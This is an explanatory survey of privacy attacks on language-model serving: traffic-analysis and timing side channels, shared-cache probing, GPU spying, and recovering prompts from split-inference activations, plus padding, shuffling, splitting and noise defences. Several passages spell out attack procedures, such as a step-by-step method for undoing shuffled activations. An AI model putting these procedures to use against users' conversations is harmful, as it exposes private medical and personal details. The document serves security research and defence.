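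Even a correct flag gives an eavesdropper much less than the text would. The classifier indicates only whether a conversation is about a subject the eavesdropper chose in advance, and it can't distinguish a money launderer from a bank clerk on a compliance course. A classifier trained to recognise questions about cancer might flag a conversation that begins "My biopsy is on Friday and my sister does not know", but the flag wouldn't reveal the day of the biopsy or anything about the sister. However, the eavesdropper often knows whose connection it is, which may be enough for a government that wants to identify people asking about protests.

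The legality of money laundering is also a narrow topic, and a model gives much the same answer about it every time. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested six broad kinds of request, such as summaries, code and mathematics, on ten open-weight models. Its classifiers identified the right kind for 67.4% of conversations using only the traffic of the reply, against 16.7% for guessing. They most often confused code with mathematics. Every conversation in the test belonged to one of the six kinds, which makes the task easier than it would be on a real network. The traffic also showed which of the ten models was answering, with 97.7% accuracy. An eavesdropper could use this to choose the right topic classifier, since both groups trained a separate one for each model.

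Zhang and colleagues tried to recover whole conversations with medical and legal apps, not just their topics. Their attacker first uses the same app as the victim and records thousands of conversations along with the traffic each one produces. The attacker then finds the recorded conversations whose traffic is most similar to the victim's and has a language model write a reply that fits the lengths observed in the victim's traffic. A second model guesses the prompt behind that reply. The attacker sends the guess to the app, compares the resulting traffic with the victim's, and repeats the process with the better matches. Zhang and colleagues report recovering about 70% of the information in each conversation on average. But the prompts followed a set structure within a narrow field, so the attacker knew much about them in advance. I would be surprised if the method did nearly as well on open-ended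 chat.

### Speed as a clue

*Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (February 2026), gathers the abstracts of *Whisper Leak* and two earlier papers. The two earlier papers exploit speculative decoding, a common way of making models faster. A quick method guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses at once and keeps the correct ones. Predictable text therefore comes out in larger bursts than surprising text, so the rhythm of the traffic depends on what the model is writing.

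Carlini and Nasr, in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, used the timing of encrypted traffic to distinguish medical advice from coding help with over 90% precision on open-source systems. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell particular messages apart or infer the user's language. An attacker who could also send messages recovered phone and credit card numbers, but only on the open-source systems.

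*When Speculation Spills Secrets* tests whether an eavesdropper can identify which of 50 known prompts a user sent, under four versions of speculative decoding. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time. With little randomness in the model's replies, the eavesdropper's accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 100% across the versions. With more randomness, it ranged from 24% to 99.6%, so the risk depends heavily on which version a provider runs.

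### Padding, batching and dummy messages

A provider can disguise the traffic in several ways. McDonald and Bar Or tested three of them on GPT-4o mini, which was harder to protect with these methods than most models.

| Measure | AUPRC before and after | Cost | Providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding: add text of random length to each message | 97.5% → 92.9% | Extra data; leaves timing visible | Cloudflare, OpenAI, Microsoft Azure, Mistral |
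| Batching: send five tokens at a time | 98.2% → 94.8% | The reply appears in jumps | Google, Anthropic and Alibaba batch tokens, probably for other reasons |
| Injection: mix in dummy messages | 98.1% → 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic | None reported |

Cloudflare added padding after the 2024 attack, and the others in the first row did so after McDonald and Bar Or warned them in June 2025. xAI also fixed the problem, while some providers declined to act or never replied. For most other models, batching five tokens at a time removed most of the risk.

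Microsoft's blog post *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes the remaining risk on Azure as no longer practical, which can be true even with scores above 90%. In the main experiment, a model with a score of 93.4% had a projected precision of only 2.3% at 10% recall, or more than 40 false alarms for each correct flag. That projection rests on the same small test set, though, and better classifiers could change the result. Padding also hides only one of the clues, packet size. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed all packet-size measurements from their classifiers' input, accuracy on the six kinds of request fell only from 67% to 59%.

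A provider's padding may not reach the user, because many companies build chatbots on another company's model and their software may pass the text on one token at a time. Zhang and colleagues tested a classifier on GPT-4o traffic. It picked the right one of ten medical categories 73% of the time from traffic sent directly by OpenAI's programming interface, which groups tokens, and 92% of the time from the traffic of a chatbot built on that interface. Users therefore can't judge from a model's name how well the connection hides its traffic.

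Users can turn streaming off where the service allows it. They then wait for the complete reply, and an eavesdropper sees roughly its total length and how long it took. Microsoft also suggests a virtual private network (VPN), which prevents anyone monitoring the local Wi-Fi from seeing which service the user is contacting. The VPN company can still observe the traffic on its way to the provider.

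### What other customers can learn from a shared cache

A reply starts sooner when the server reuses the KV cache of an earlier prompt that began with the same text. If all customers share one cache, anyone can send a text that another customer may have sent and time the first token of the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody sent the same text recently. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers keep cached prompts for between about five minutes and 24 hours.

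*Governing the KV Cache* (2026) credits Song and colleagues with the first attack of this kind, in 2024. They reconstructed prompts token by token on vLLM, a widely used open-source server program, by extending each guess that produced a fast reply. The attack needed about 113 queries per token, even with a language model proposing likely continuations. The guess has to match from the first token, including any instructions an app puts before the user's words. Standard forms with a few possible entries are therefore much easier targets than personal messages.

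The simplest remedy is a separate cache for each customer. vLLM can do this with a salt, a value that the server mixes into the labels of cached text so that identical prompts from different customers no longer match. Sun and Xiao report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Fireworks limit their caches to one organisation, workspace or account. With separate caches, the server must repeat work whenever two customers send the same long text. *Mirage* (2026) describes a compromise, SafeKV, which tries to detect sensitive text and shares only the rest.

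Separating users by account fails when many people unknowingly share one. Some companies resell access to models and forward all their customers' requests under a single credential, so the provider sees one customer. *KeyPooling* (2026) traced identities through five such gateways and found that a later relay could overwrite the label an earlier one had used to keep customers apart. To keep users separate, the company that can tell them apart has to pass that information on.

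Other proposals keep the shared cache and try to hide the time it saves, for instance by delaying fast replies. Sun and Xiao showed that this is hard because a server processes waiting requests in order, in steps of limited size. If it can skip part of one request, every request behind it moves forward. In their test, a match of 1,024 tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore send the guess between two groups of tiny requests and time those requests, which works even if the server disguises the timing of its reply to the guess.

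Sun and Xiao measured success as the chance of answering "cached" when the text was in the cache, minus the chance of answering "cached" when it wasn't. On one server running at up to half its capacity, a single guess scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Random delays had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply, depending on the test, to lower the score to 0.1. Such delays would be many times longer than the time the cache saves. They also proved that if no customer can detect a match, no customer gains any speed from other people's text, and only the provider benefits from the saved work.

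The attack checks whether a text the attacker already has is in the cache, but it doesn't reconstruct unknown texts. The researchers tested it on their own servers, not on a commercial service. As in traffic analysis, positive results are less reliable when targets are rare. If only one candidate text in 1,000 is in the cache, the data show only that a positive result has at least a 14% chance of being right.

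### A spy on the same graphics card

Two customers may also share a graphics card. In *SparLeak*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) attacked models that use sparse attention, which handles long texts by using only the most relevant earlier tokens at each step. The parts of the KV cache that the model reads therefore depend on the user's prompt and the model's output. As in the processor-cache attacks on a user's own machine, a spy program on the same card can time its own memory accesses to infer which regions the model has been using.

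Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to interpret these patterns and tested them on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers identified attributes of the prompt, such as the user's illness or age group, with 90.9% accuracy on average. Accuracy for illness, which had 60 possible values, ranged from 80.5% to 98.8%. The classifiers also recovered 87.3% of the tokens in the replies.

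These results depend on conditions that favoured the attacker. The app put the same publicly known instructions before every prompt, and the attacker prepared with thousands of example queries. The classifiers chose reply tokens from a limited list for each task, not the whole vocabulary. All tests ran on one type of GPU, the NVIDIA L20, and the attacker and victim shared the card without any partition between them.

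Giving each customer a separate card, or partitioning a shared card's caches, would block the attack but make expensive hardware less flexible to use. Ordinary attention, which reads all the earlier tokens, would remove the telltale pattern but also the speed gain. When Chen and colleagues swapped 30% of the model's selected tokens for random ones, the attack's success on LLaMA3-8B fell from 90% to 73%, but the ROUGE score of the model's answers, a measure of their quality, fell from 0.48 to 0.16.

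## If only intermediate activations leave the device, can the text be recovered?

In split inference, the user's device runs the first few layers and sends the server an activation for each token instead of the text. Each activation is a list of numbers. A person looking at them could not read "My biopsy is on Friday and my sister does not know", and some designers treat this as privacy protection. Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, calls activations "abstract geometric objects" and says recovering the text from them is computationally intractable for anyone without the embedding matrices.

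A server with a copy of the device's layers can run guesses at the text through them and compare the results with what the device sent. Anyone can download the layers of an open-weight model, and a provider that keeps its model secret still has its own copy. Researchers with access to the device's layers have recovered nearly all of the prompt in most of their tests, but results vary much more without that access.

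### Different prompts give different activations

It would be reasonable to expect the layers to lose information. Normalisation rescales every vector and discards its original size, and attention blends values from many tokens into one vector. If two prompts could produce the same activations, no attacker could tell which of them the user had typed. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that this almost never happens in models of the usual design. Let r(s; θ) be the vector that a model with parameters θ computes for the last token of prompt s. Then, with probability one,

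s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ)

Mathematicians call a function with this property injective. To prove it, take any two prompts and consider the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the parameters:

d(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The model consists of smooth operations such as multiplication, exponentials and square roots, which makes d a real-analytic function of the parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters for which the two prompts give different vectors. Training starts from random parameters, which have no chance of landing exactly on a set without volume. Gradient descent changes the distribution of possible parameters without putting any probability on such a set, so the two prompts still give different vectors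 with probability 1 after any finite number of training steps.

The result also applies to activations from the middle of the model. If two prompts produced identical activations at the layer where the device sends them to the server, the remaining layers would compute identical final vectors, which the theorem rules out.

The proof assumes that training uses step sizes between 0 and 1 and that every function inside the layers is smooth. Someone could still build an exception by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Rounding is a more practical concern. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic and doesn't guarantee a minimum difference between vectors, so a computer could round two very similar vectors to the same values.

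Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models by comparing the vectors of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. They counted any pair less than 0.000001 apart as a collision, but the closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They also found no collisions in models whose weights they had compressed to 4 or 8 bits.

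Even so, a function that gives different outputs for different inputs can be very hard to reverse. Cryptographic hash functions, which computers use to identify files, are like this in practice. An attacker could try inputs until one matches, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens there are 150,000³⁶, or about 10¹⁸⁶, possible 36-token prompts, too many for any computer to try.

### Guessing one token at a time

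Unlike a hash, a language model's activations let an attacker recover the text one token at a time. In the usual design, each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. In the biopsy sentence, the first vector depends only on "My", so the attacker runs every vocabulary entry through the device's layers as a one-token prompt and keeps the entry whose vector matches. The attacker then tries every entry after "My", finds "biopsy", and continues to the end of the prompt.

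For 36 tokens, this takes at most 36 × 150,000 = 5.4 million guesses. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that their version of the procedure, SipIt, recovers the exact prompt with probability one under the theorem's assumptions.

SipIt usually needs far fewer guesses than the maximum because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to try first. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, using GPT-2 Small, an old and very small model. It recovered every token and took 28 seconds per prompt on average, compared with 65 minutes for guessing in random order. On a compressed Llama-3.1-8B, it tried only about 0.2% of the vocabulary for each token, but a 10-token prompt still took about nine minutes.

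SipIt picks the right token even when the received vector contains an error, as long as the error is smaller than Δ/2. Here Δ is the smallest distance between the vectors that any two candidate tokens would produce at a given position. Ordinary rounding errors are below this limit, but a defence that adds noise has to exceed it.

SipIt needs the vector for every position, which split inference gives the attacker. In theory, the last token's vector alone identifies the whole prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) contrasts attacks on hidden states with attacks on text embeddings, where one vector represents a whole passage. Attacks on embeddings typically train a separate model to generate similar text, whereas having a vector for each token lets the attacker recover the exact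 words one position at a time.

### Searching for all the tokens at once

Fan, Wang and colleagues found a faster method, ActInv, which searches for the whole prompt at once by making many small adjustments to a guess. It adjusts embeddings rather than tokens because embeddings are lists of numbers, which can change slightly, whereas there is no token halfway between "biopsy" and "birthday". It converts the result to tokens at the end.

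Let F stand for the device's layers, h for the activations the server received, and X for a guessed array of embeddings with one row per token. ActInv looks for

X* = arg min_X dist(F(X), h)

where dist is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of vectors and ignores their lengths. The search starts from rows picked at random from the embedding matrix. At each step it computes how a small change in every number of X would affect the distance, then changes all of them slightly in the direction that reduces it. After 2,000 steps, ActInv replaces each row with the token whose embedding is nearest:

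x̂ⱼ = arg min_v dist(X*ⱼ, e_v)

Here X*ⱼ is row j of the result and e_v is the embedding of token v.

Fan and colleagues tested ActInv on ten models from the Qwen3 and Falcon3 families, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, and kept the first five layers on the device. The inputs were general questions averaging 36 tokens and medical consultations averaging 112. Precision, the share of recovered tokens that were correct, ranged from 95.7% to 100%. Recall, the share of the original tokens that the attack recovered, ranged from 92.1% to 99.9%. The smallest Falcon3 model gave the lowest scores in both tests. Attacking Qwen3-8B took about seven minutes per question on one consumer graphics card.

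ActInv was about as accurate as SipIt and six times faster. Because SipIt was so slow, Fan and colleagues ran this comparison on prompts cut to a tenth of their length, or about four tokens on average. Their calculations suggest that the speed gap would be wider for longer prompts, because the computation for n tokens grows as n² for ActInv and n³ for SipIt, given the same number of search steps.

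The ActInv paper also cites the injectivity theorem as a reason to trust its method, since identical activations imply identical prompts. But the theorem only covers prompts made of real tokens, and ActInv searches among arrays of numbers that mostly don't correspond to any token. Some of these arrays could produce almost the right activations and still map to the wrong words. This seems to happen rarely after five layers, but it becomes a serious problem deeper in the model.

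### When the attacker sits deep inside the model

In a volunteer network, a curious participant may hold layers near the end of the model. Qu and colleagues studied chains of three to five machines in which the user runs the first and another tries to recover the prompt. They found that many meaningless arrays of embeddings produce nearly the same activations as the real prompt. After 60 layers of the 65-billion-parameter Llama model, a plain search followed by nearest-token matching, much like ActInv, recovered only 38% of the tokens.

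They raised this to 88% with two changes. First, a penalty during the search keeps every row close to the embedding of some real token. Second, the attacker chooses tokens from left to right, shortlisting for each position the ten tokens nearest to the search result and ten likely next tokens predicted by a smaller language model. The attacker runs each candidate through the layers, as SipIt does, and keeps the one that best fits the received activation.

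For a chain of five machines, the results on airline reviews depended only modestly on the attacker's place in the chain:

| Layers before the attacker's machine | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens recovered | 93.2% | 91.0% | 89.9% | 87.5% |
| Names and other key terms recovered without error | 77.3% | 69.5% | 67.5% | 65.5% |

The second row is lower because a name often consists of several tokens, and one wrong token makes the whole name wrong. In one review, the attack reproduced nearly everything after the opening, but the flight number JP650 became "pp250" and the 28th of August became the 8th. Such errors might protect an account number while still leaving the user's question clear. Qu and colleagues reported the problem to the developers of Petals and LocalAI, another project that supports volunteer chains, and gave them 60 days before publishing.

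Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, used another method to recover text from deep layers. When they searched for the embeddings directly, the gradients had already reached about 10¹² at layer 8 of a 32-layer model, far too large for a stable search. They instead wrote each guessed embedding as a weighted sum of fixed vectors derived from the embedding matrix, and searched for the weights while keeping them within bounds.

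They tested this on short prompts to Llama-2-7B and scored the recovered tokens with F1, which combines precision and recall, on a scale of 0 to 100. The score was 83 at layer 8, 75 at layer 24 and 56 after the last layer. The share of prompts recovered without error fell from 48% at layer 8 to 4% after the last layer. Running more layers on the device therefore makes the text harder to recover, but a device that can run 24 of the 32 layers can nearly run the whole model, in which case it wouldn't need the server.

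A long prompt gives little protection either. It makes the search slower, but each extra token has its own vector, so the attacker has as much information about each word. Dong and colleagues attacked the 25 longest prompts in each of four medical and coding datasets, using activations from the middle of Llama-3-8B. With the best settings, the average F1 was between 92 and 98. They recovered the longest prompt, which had 4,112 tokens (roughly 3,000 words), with an F1 of about 87. They recovered none of the long prompts perfectly. Many of the mistakes were words with similar embeddings, such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

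Larger models also take more resources to attack, with a 70-billion-parameter model requiring seven times as much time and ten times as much memory as the 8-billion-parameter one. Attacking every prompt a busy server handles would therefore take a lot of computation, but an attacker interested in one person can store the activations and work on them later.

### What if the attacker doesn't have the first layers?

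All the attacks above use the weights of the layers that come before the attacker's. An outside auditor whom a company allows to inspect activations might not have these weights, and a server might not have them if its customers have changed the layers on their own devices. Such an attacker can still learn to recover text from examples if it can obtain activations for known text.

Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, consider an attacker who takes part in a volunteer network as both a user and a server. The attacker sends prompts through the network, records the activations that arrive at the server, and so collects pairs of tokens and vectors. Luo and colleagues varied what the attacker has to work with:

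| Queries the attacker can send | Text the attacker has | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | The same kind as the victim's prompts | Over 90% |
| Unlimited | A different kind | Over 90% |
| Limited, down to about one token for each vocabulary entry | None | Mostly over 50% |

The attack works because a token's activation depends much more on the token itself than on the words before it. Luo and colleagues compared "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same sentence about a cat. After the first layer, the vectors for "dog" and "cat" were far apart, while those for "sitting", "on", "the" and "floor" barely differed. Vectors for the same token therefore form a cluster, and a simple classifier can learn to identify the token from its vector. The classifier handles each position separately, so a mistake doesn't affect the words that follow, however long the prompt is.

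About 200 examples of each token were enough to train an accurate classifier. Classifiers did worse on a different kind of text mainly because some of its tokens never occurred in the training text. A classifier trained on Wikipedia identified 98% of the tokens in other Wikipedia text but only 61% in a set of questions, where about a quarter of the tokens were missing from its training data. Luo and colleagues fixed this by placing the missing tokens in random sequences and running those through the network too.

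An attacker with few queries starts by matching each vector to the nearest known example. The attacker then adds the most confident matches to a classifier's training data and uses a language model to fill in the remaining gaps. This attack depends more on the layer's distance from the input. In one GPT-2 model, the initial matching correctly identified 77% of the tokens at layer 2 but only 11% at layer 30.

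Fan and colleagues got a much weaker result when they tried Luo and colleagues' classifier approach on Qwen3-8B, where precision and recall averaged 43%. They may not have got the best performance out of a rival method, and the two groups used different models, so it's hard to say which figure is more typical. An attacker without the weights probably can't count on reaching 90%.

Dong and colleagues trained a model on pairs of activations and text to translate the activations of Llama-3.1-8B directly into English. On short prompts from the same collection as the training data, it reached an F1 of 97, higher than their own attack using the model weights had scored on short prompts to Llama-2. It was much less reliable on unfamiliar text. After training on general instructions, it reconstructed descriptions of mental health problems well but produced nothing meaningful from coding prompts.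 It also tended to skip whole sentences in long prompts.

### Private changes to the device's layers

Fine-tuning the device's layers and keeping the new weights secret would deny the attacker an exact copy of those layers. Whether this helps seems to depend on how far the weights move from the public version.

Dong and colleagues attacked two models derived from Llama-3-8B, a medical version and Llama-3.1. An attacker can tell from the activations which public family a model belongs to, so the researchers fine-tuned their own copy of Llama-3 until its activations resembled the target's, then ran the search on the copy. The F1 scores were only about 17 to 43. They attribute the drop to changes in the embedding matrix and the layers, which lead the search to slightly wrong embeddings and so the wrong tokens.

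Qu and colleagues had far more success when the unknown part was a LoRA adapter. Their attacker knows the public model but not the adapters in the earlier machines' layers. The attack starts by assuming that the adapters do nothing. It then recovers a version of the prompt, adjusts the assumed adapters so that this prompt fits the activations better, and repeats both steps. It recovered 85% to 90% of the prompt tokens on three fine-tuned models, close to the results with full knowledge of the weights. A LoRA adapter changes the model only slightly, so the public model is already a good approximation of the fine-tuned one. Someone who relies on secret weights would have to change them more than a LoRA adapter does, and still prevent the attacker from collecting examples.

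Cunningham built a system whose privacy depends on secret weights. It splits Mistral 7B between the user's graphics card and a rented one in the cloud. The user's machine holds the embedding matrix, the first two and last two layers, and the final matrix that scores the vocabulary, while the cloud runs the 28 layers in between. Over an internet connection with a round trip of about 80 milliseconds, the system generated 8.7 to 9.3 tokens per second. The local card could run the whole model at about 39 tokens per second, so splitting makes sense only for models that don't fit on it.

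To measure the leak, Cunningham trained a small neural network to name each token from its activation:

| Layers at the start of the model on the user's machine | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens recovered | 58.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 34.8% |

Each extra local layer adds only about 3 milliseconds per token, but the benefit of using eight layers was measured against a weak attacker. The attacker's network learned from about 880 examples, so it saw at most 880 of the model's 32,000 tokens, whereas Luo and colleagues used about 200 examples of every token. It also ignored the surrounding words, which would have helped it correct mistakes. Cunningham calls the results a lower bound on the leak and reports that they varied by about 10% between runs. The fall from 59% to 35% probably reflects some real protection against an attacker with few examples, but it is weak evidence of protection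 against one with many.

Cunningham acknowledges that with the public version of Mistral 7B, the cloud operator could download the missing layers and use SipIt or ActInv. Cunningham suggests that each organisation fine-tune its local layers and keep them private. The operator would then also struggle to collect examples of text paired with activations, since only the organisation's machines could produce them. It might still learn from text it already knows, such as a public document that a user pastes in or fixed instructions before every prompt. Cunningham expects random changes to the weights to fail against an attacker who can train on the altered activations, but hasn't tested this.

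Keeping the last layers on the user's machine also prevents the cloud from choosing the words of the reply. In the protocol that Fan and colleagues studied, the server chooses them. The reply is still exposed in the same way as the prompt, because the user's machine has to run each new token through the first layers and upload its activation before the model can continue. The cloud also computes the activations it sends back, which are only two layers away from the final scores.

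*From Prompts to Responses* (2026) describes an attack on both the prompt and the reply. The attacker uses a trained model to roughly estimate the prompt from the uploaded activations, and an approximate copy of the last layers to roughly estimate the reply from the returned activations. The attacker then refines the two estimates together. If the reply to the biopsy sentence began by repeating the day of the appointment, the attacker would have a second chance to recover "Friday".

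### Personal details without the full text

An attacker may want to know only one thing about a user, such as an illness or a location. In *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations*, Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026) infer such attributes from activations without reconstructing the prompt. Earlier attacks of this kind usually needed a training set pairing vectors with known attributes. Lyu and colleagues instead represent each value from a list of candidates in the same space as the activations and pick the best match.

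Comparing activations directly is unreliable for two reasons. First, vectors from the same layer tend to cluster around certain directions, which makes unrelated words look similar to a degree that varies by layer. Lyu and colleagues correct for this before comparing. Second, a tokeniser may split a word like "fibromyalgia" into several pieces, so they slide a window along the prompt and compare several neighbouring activations with each candidate.

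In tests with three language models, the top match was correct up to 99.7% of the time for medical records, 98.6% for human rights cases and 98.0% for airline reviews. This task is easier than recovering text because the attacker only has to match the right answer from a list of candidates, and they can't find an illness they didn't list.

Qu and colleagues had earlier argued that attribute inference isn't a practical threat to split models, because prompts are long and often mention several values of the same attribute, which would confuse the attacker. Lyu and colleagues' results, on datasets with the same names, count against the idea that long prompts defeat such attacks. But part of the objection still applies, because matching a word doesn't show whom it describes. If someone asks about a sister's diabetes and their own biopsy, the attacker couldn't tell from a list of matched words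 which one concerns whom.

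## Do noise, shuffling or splitting the text among machines prevent recovery?

A server that has a copy of the device's layers can recover most of a prompt from the activations it receives. Several defences try to prevent this by changing what leaves the device. They shuffle the activations, divide the tokens among several machines, add noise, or rewrite the prompt. They need no special hardware and run much faster than cryptographic protocols, which let a server compute on text it can't read. But few have a proof that covers the whole prompt, so the evidence for each comes largely from the attacks its designers tried.

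### Shuffled activations

Cryptographic protocols spend much of their time on non-linear steps such as softmax. Shuffling the numbers that go into such a step only shuffles the results in the same way. *PermLLM* (2024), *CENTAUR* (2024) and a scheme called STIP use this to avoid much of the cryptography. One party puts the numbers in a secret random order, and another computes on them unencrypted without knowing the order. In STIP, a third party generates the permutations and adjusts the model's weights to fit them, according to Dria's *Towards Feasible Private Distributed LLM Inference*. PermLLM takes about three seconds per token.

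With shuffling, the party doing the computation sees every number but not its original position. This looked safe because 1,000 numbers have about 10²⁵⁶⁷ possible orders. PermLLM shuffles the rows and then the numbers within each row, which gives h!(n!)ʰ possibilities for h rows of n numbers, and the paper describes the chance of guessing the right one as negligible. In the CENTAUR paper's experiments, an existing attack recovered over 90% of the text from unshuffled values, while the same kinds of attack failed on shuffled ones. However, the attackers did not try to account for the shuffling.

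An attacker who wants the prompt doesn't need to find the permutation. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden No More*, recovered prompts from shuffled activations by guessing one token at a time, much as SipIt does with unshuffled ones. Pal, Choi and colleagues, in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, a blog post by members of the same team, explain the steps:

1. Run every vocabulary entry through the layers as a one-token prompt, and sort the numbers in each resulting vector from smallest to largest.
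2. Sort the numbers in each received row in the same way.
3. Look for a vocabulary entry whose sorted numbers match one of the rows. Only the first token's row can match, because every later row also depends on earlier words.
4. Keep that token, set its row aside, and repeat the search for the second token, then the third.

Sorting works because shuffling changes the position of each number but not its value. The vectors (0.3, −0.5, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.6, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3) both become (−0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6) when sorted. Two different prompts could produce the same sorted list, but this rarely happens with thousands of numbers per vector.

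The same token can produce slightly different numbers on different hardware, so the attack accepts any match within a small distance, which the researchers set using a few sample prompts. The attack uses a language model to predict likely next tokens, so it usually tries about 100 per position instead of half the vocabulary. It typically recovers a 50-token prompt in less than two minutes. Pal and colleagues tested it on 1,000 prompts at six depths in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. It recovered nearly all of them perfectly when only the row order was secret. The share of perfect recoveries was slightly lower with both kinds of shuffling, and the imperfect ones still revealed much of the text.

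In these tests, the team assumed that the attacker knows the model's weights, but they also extended the attack to versions of STIP and CENTAUR with secret weights. PermLLM's designers had considered an attacker who tries possible inputs until one matches, but dismissed the danger partly because their protocol gives the shuffled values to the user, not the model provider. The attack therefore matters most when someone other than the user receives those values.

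### Different tokens on different machines

The team that broke the shuffling schemes also proposed a replacement. *Cascade* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) gives each machine the rows of numbers for only some of the tokens, without altering the numbers. Most of a layer's work treats each token separately, so a machine can do it with just its own rows. The exception is attention, which compares each token's query vector with the key vectors of other tokens and uses the results to blend their value vectors. Cascade assigns this step to other machines, each of which handles the queries from one group of tokens and the keys and values from another.

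The first set of machines then combines the partial results. If oⱼ is the attention output computed from group j, and wⱼ is the sum of the exponentials of the attention scores in that group, the full output is

o = Σⱼ wⱼoⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

This equals what ordinary attention would give, so Cascade doesn't make the model's answers worse.

Suppose three machines share "My biopsy is on Friday and my sister does not know" in runs of two tokens, with one token per word. The first machine gets "My biopsy" and "my sister". To use the matching attack, it has to guess the four words between those runs all at once, because it has no row to check each one against. With Gemma-2's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10²¹ combinations. A language model that proposes likely words would greatly reduce that number, so a real system needs wider gaps. With eight machines and runs of eight tokens, each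 gap is 56 tokens long.

Thomas and colleagues also trained a model to fill in the missing tokens from the activations after one layer. Its reconstructions scored 0.70 on ROUGE-L when single tokens were dealt in turn to four machines, and 0.22 when runs of eight tokens were dealt to eight machines. The attention machines receive tokens from two groups, so their share of each group has to be smaller. Splitting each group into four lowered the score for reconstructions from these machines to 0.24.

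These scores measure how well a machine can guess the text it doesn't have. At the start of the model, each machine receives the embeddings of its own tokens, which it can convert back into words without an attack. With runs of eight tokens, the first machine could read "My biopsy is on Friday and my sister". Longer runs make the rest of a long prompt harder to guess, but they also make it more likely that one machine receives a complete private statement.

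Cascade is faster than cryptographic methods. Thomas and colleagues timed it on BERT-Base, a small older model, with a 128-token prompt. Ordinary inference took 0.09 seconds, Cascade took 0.74 seconds with eight groups on 18 machines, and two cryptographic systems took 34 and 55 seconds. Cascade sent 0.08 gigabytes between machines, while the cryptographic systems sent 11 to 12 gigabytes.

Thomas and colleagues describe the scheme's security as statistical, not provable. It depends on the machines' owners not sharing what they receive, because if the owners pool their rows, they have the whole prompt. This is a serious weakness in an open volunteer network, where one person could run many of the machines under different names.

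### Noise and deleted values

Adding random noise is the oldest of these ideas. In Split-and-Denoise (Mai and colleagues, 2024), the device adds noise to every token's embedding, the server runs the model on the noisy embeddings, and the device removes noise from the result. *SharedRequest* (Mai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead researcher, classifies Split-and-Denoise as unsuited to generating text.

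Noise added to embeddings has to be very large to hide a token. In *Reconstruction Attack-Resistant Inference Paradigm for LLM Cloud Services* (2026), Ye, Luo and colleagues blended the embeddings of up to eight random tokens in random proportions. The token nearest to the blend was almost always one of those used to make it, so the embeddings must lie far apart. Noise that moves a vector only part of the way towards another token therefore leaves the original easy to identify. One noise level that gave almost no privacy still cut Llama-3-8B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 78% to 2%.

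Adding noise to the activations after the first few layers works no better. Fan and Wang tested noise against ActInv, their attack that searches for the whole prompt at once. They also tested sparsification, which sets the smallest values to zero, and their own defence, PriPert. The figures below are for general questions put to Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whose answers GPT-4o graded from 0 to 4.

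| Defence | Strength | Attack precision | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.01 | 99.4% | 3.07 |
| | 0.1 | 94.5% | 2.64 |
| | 1 | 3.6% | 0.54 |
| Sparsification | 50% set to zero | 92.9% | 2.36 |
| | 90% set to zero | 27.8% | 1.62 |
| PriPert | 10% set to zero | 88.6% | 3.22 |
| | 50% set to zero | 37.3% | 2.92 |
| | 90% set to zero | 3.5% | 2.34 |

Random noise barely hindered the attack until it was strong enough to ruin the answers. To explain why, Fan and Wang looked at how errors pass backwards through a layer. If a small change Δ in a layer's input changes its output by δ, then approximately

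δ ≈ ΔJ

where the matrix J lists how strongly each output depends on each input. Suppose a layer shrinks some difference tenfold. An attacker working backwards then has to enlarge it tenfold, so an error of 0.01 in the output becomes an error of 0.1 in the reconstructed input. Fan and Wang's *perturbation amplification factor* is meant to measure this enlargement, averaged over random noise. A high value should mean that the layer is hard to invert.

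In Falcon3-1B, the factor ranged from 0.12 to 5.28. It was consistently low in the simple non-linear functions inside each layer, which many people had expected to make inversion hard. Without those functions, the model produced only meaningless characters.

The evidence for the factor itself is confusing. Fan and Wang predicted that attack scores would rise with the factor of the bypassed layer, but the correlations they report are negative, from −0.59 to −0.81. PriPert's test results don't depend on this measure being right, though.

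PriPert is based on the observation that the direction of a change to the activations matters as well as its size. The device calculates which changes would most disrupt a reconstruction and uses this to choose which values to set to zero. In the table, PriPert has a much better trade-off than the other two methods. It also weakened earlier attacks. With half the values set to zero on Qwen3-8B, the average of precision and recall for Qu and colleagues' method was 46%, compared with 96% under ordinary sparsification.

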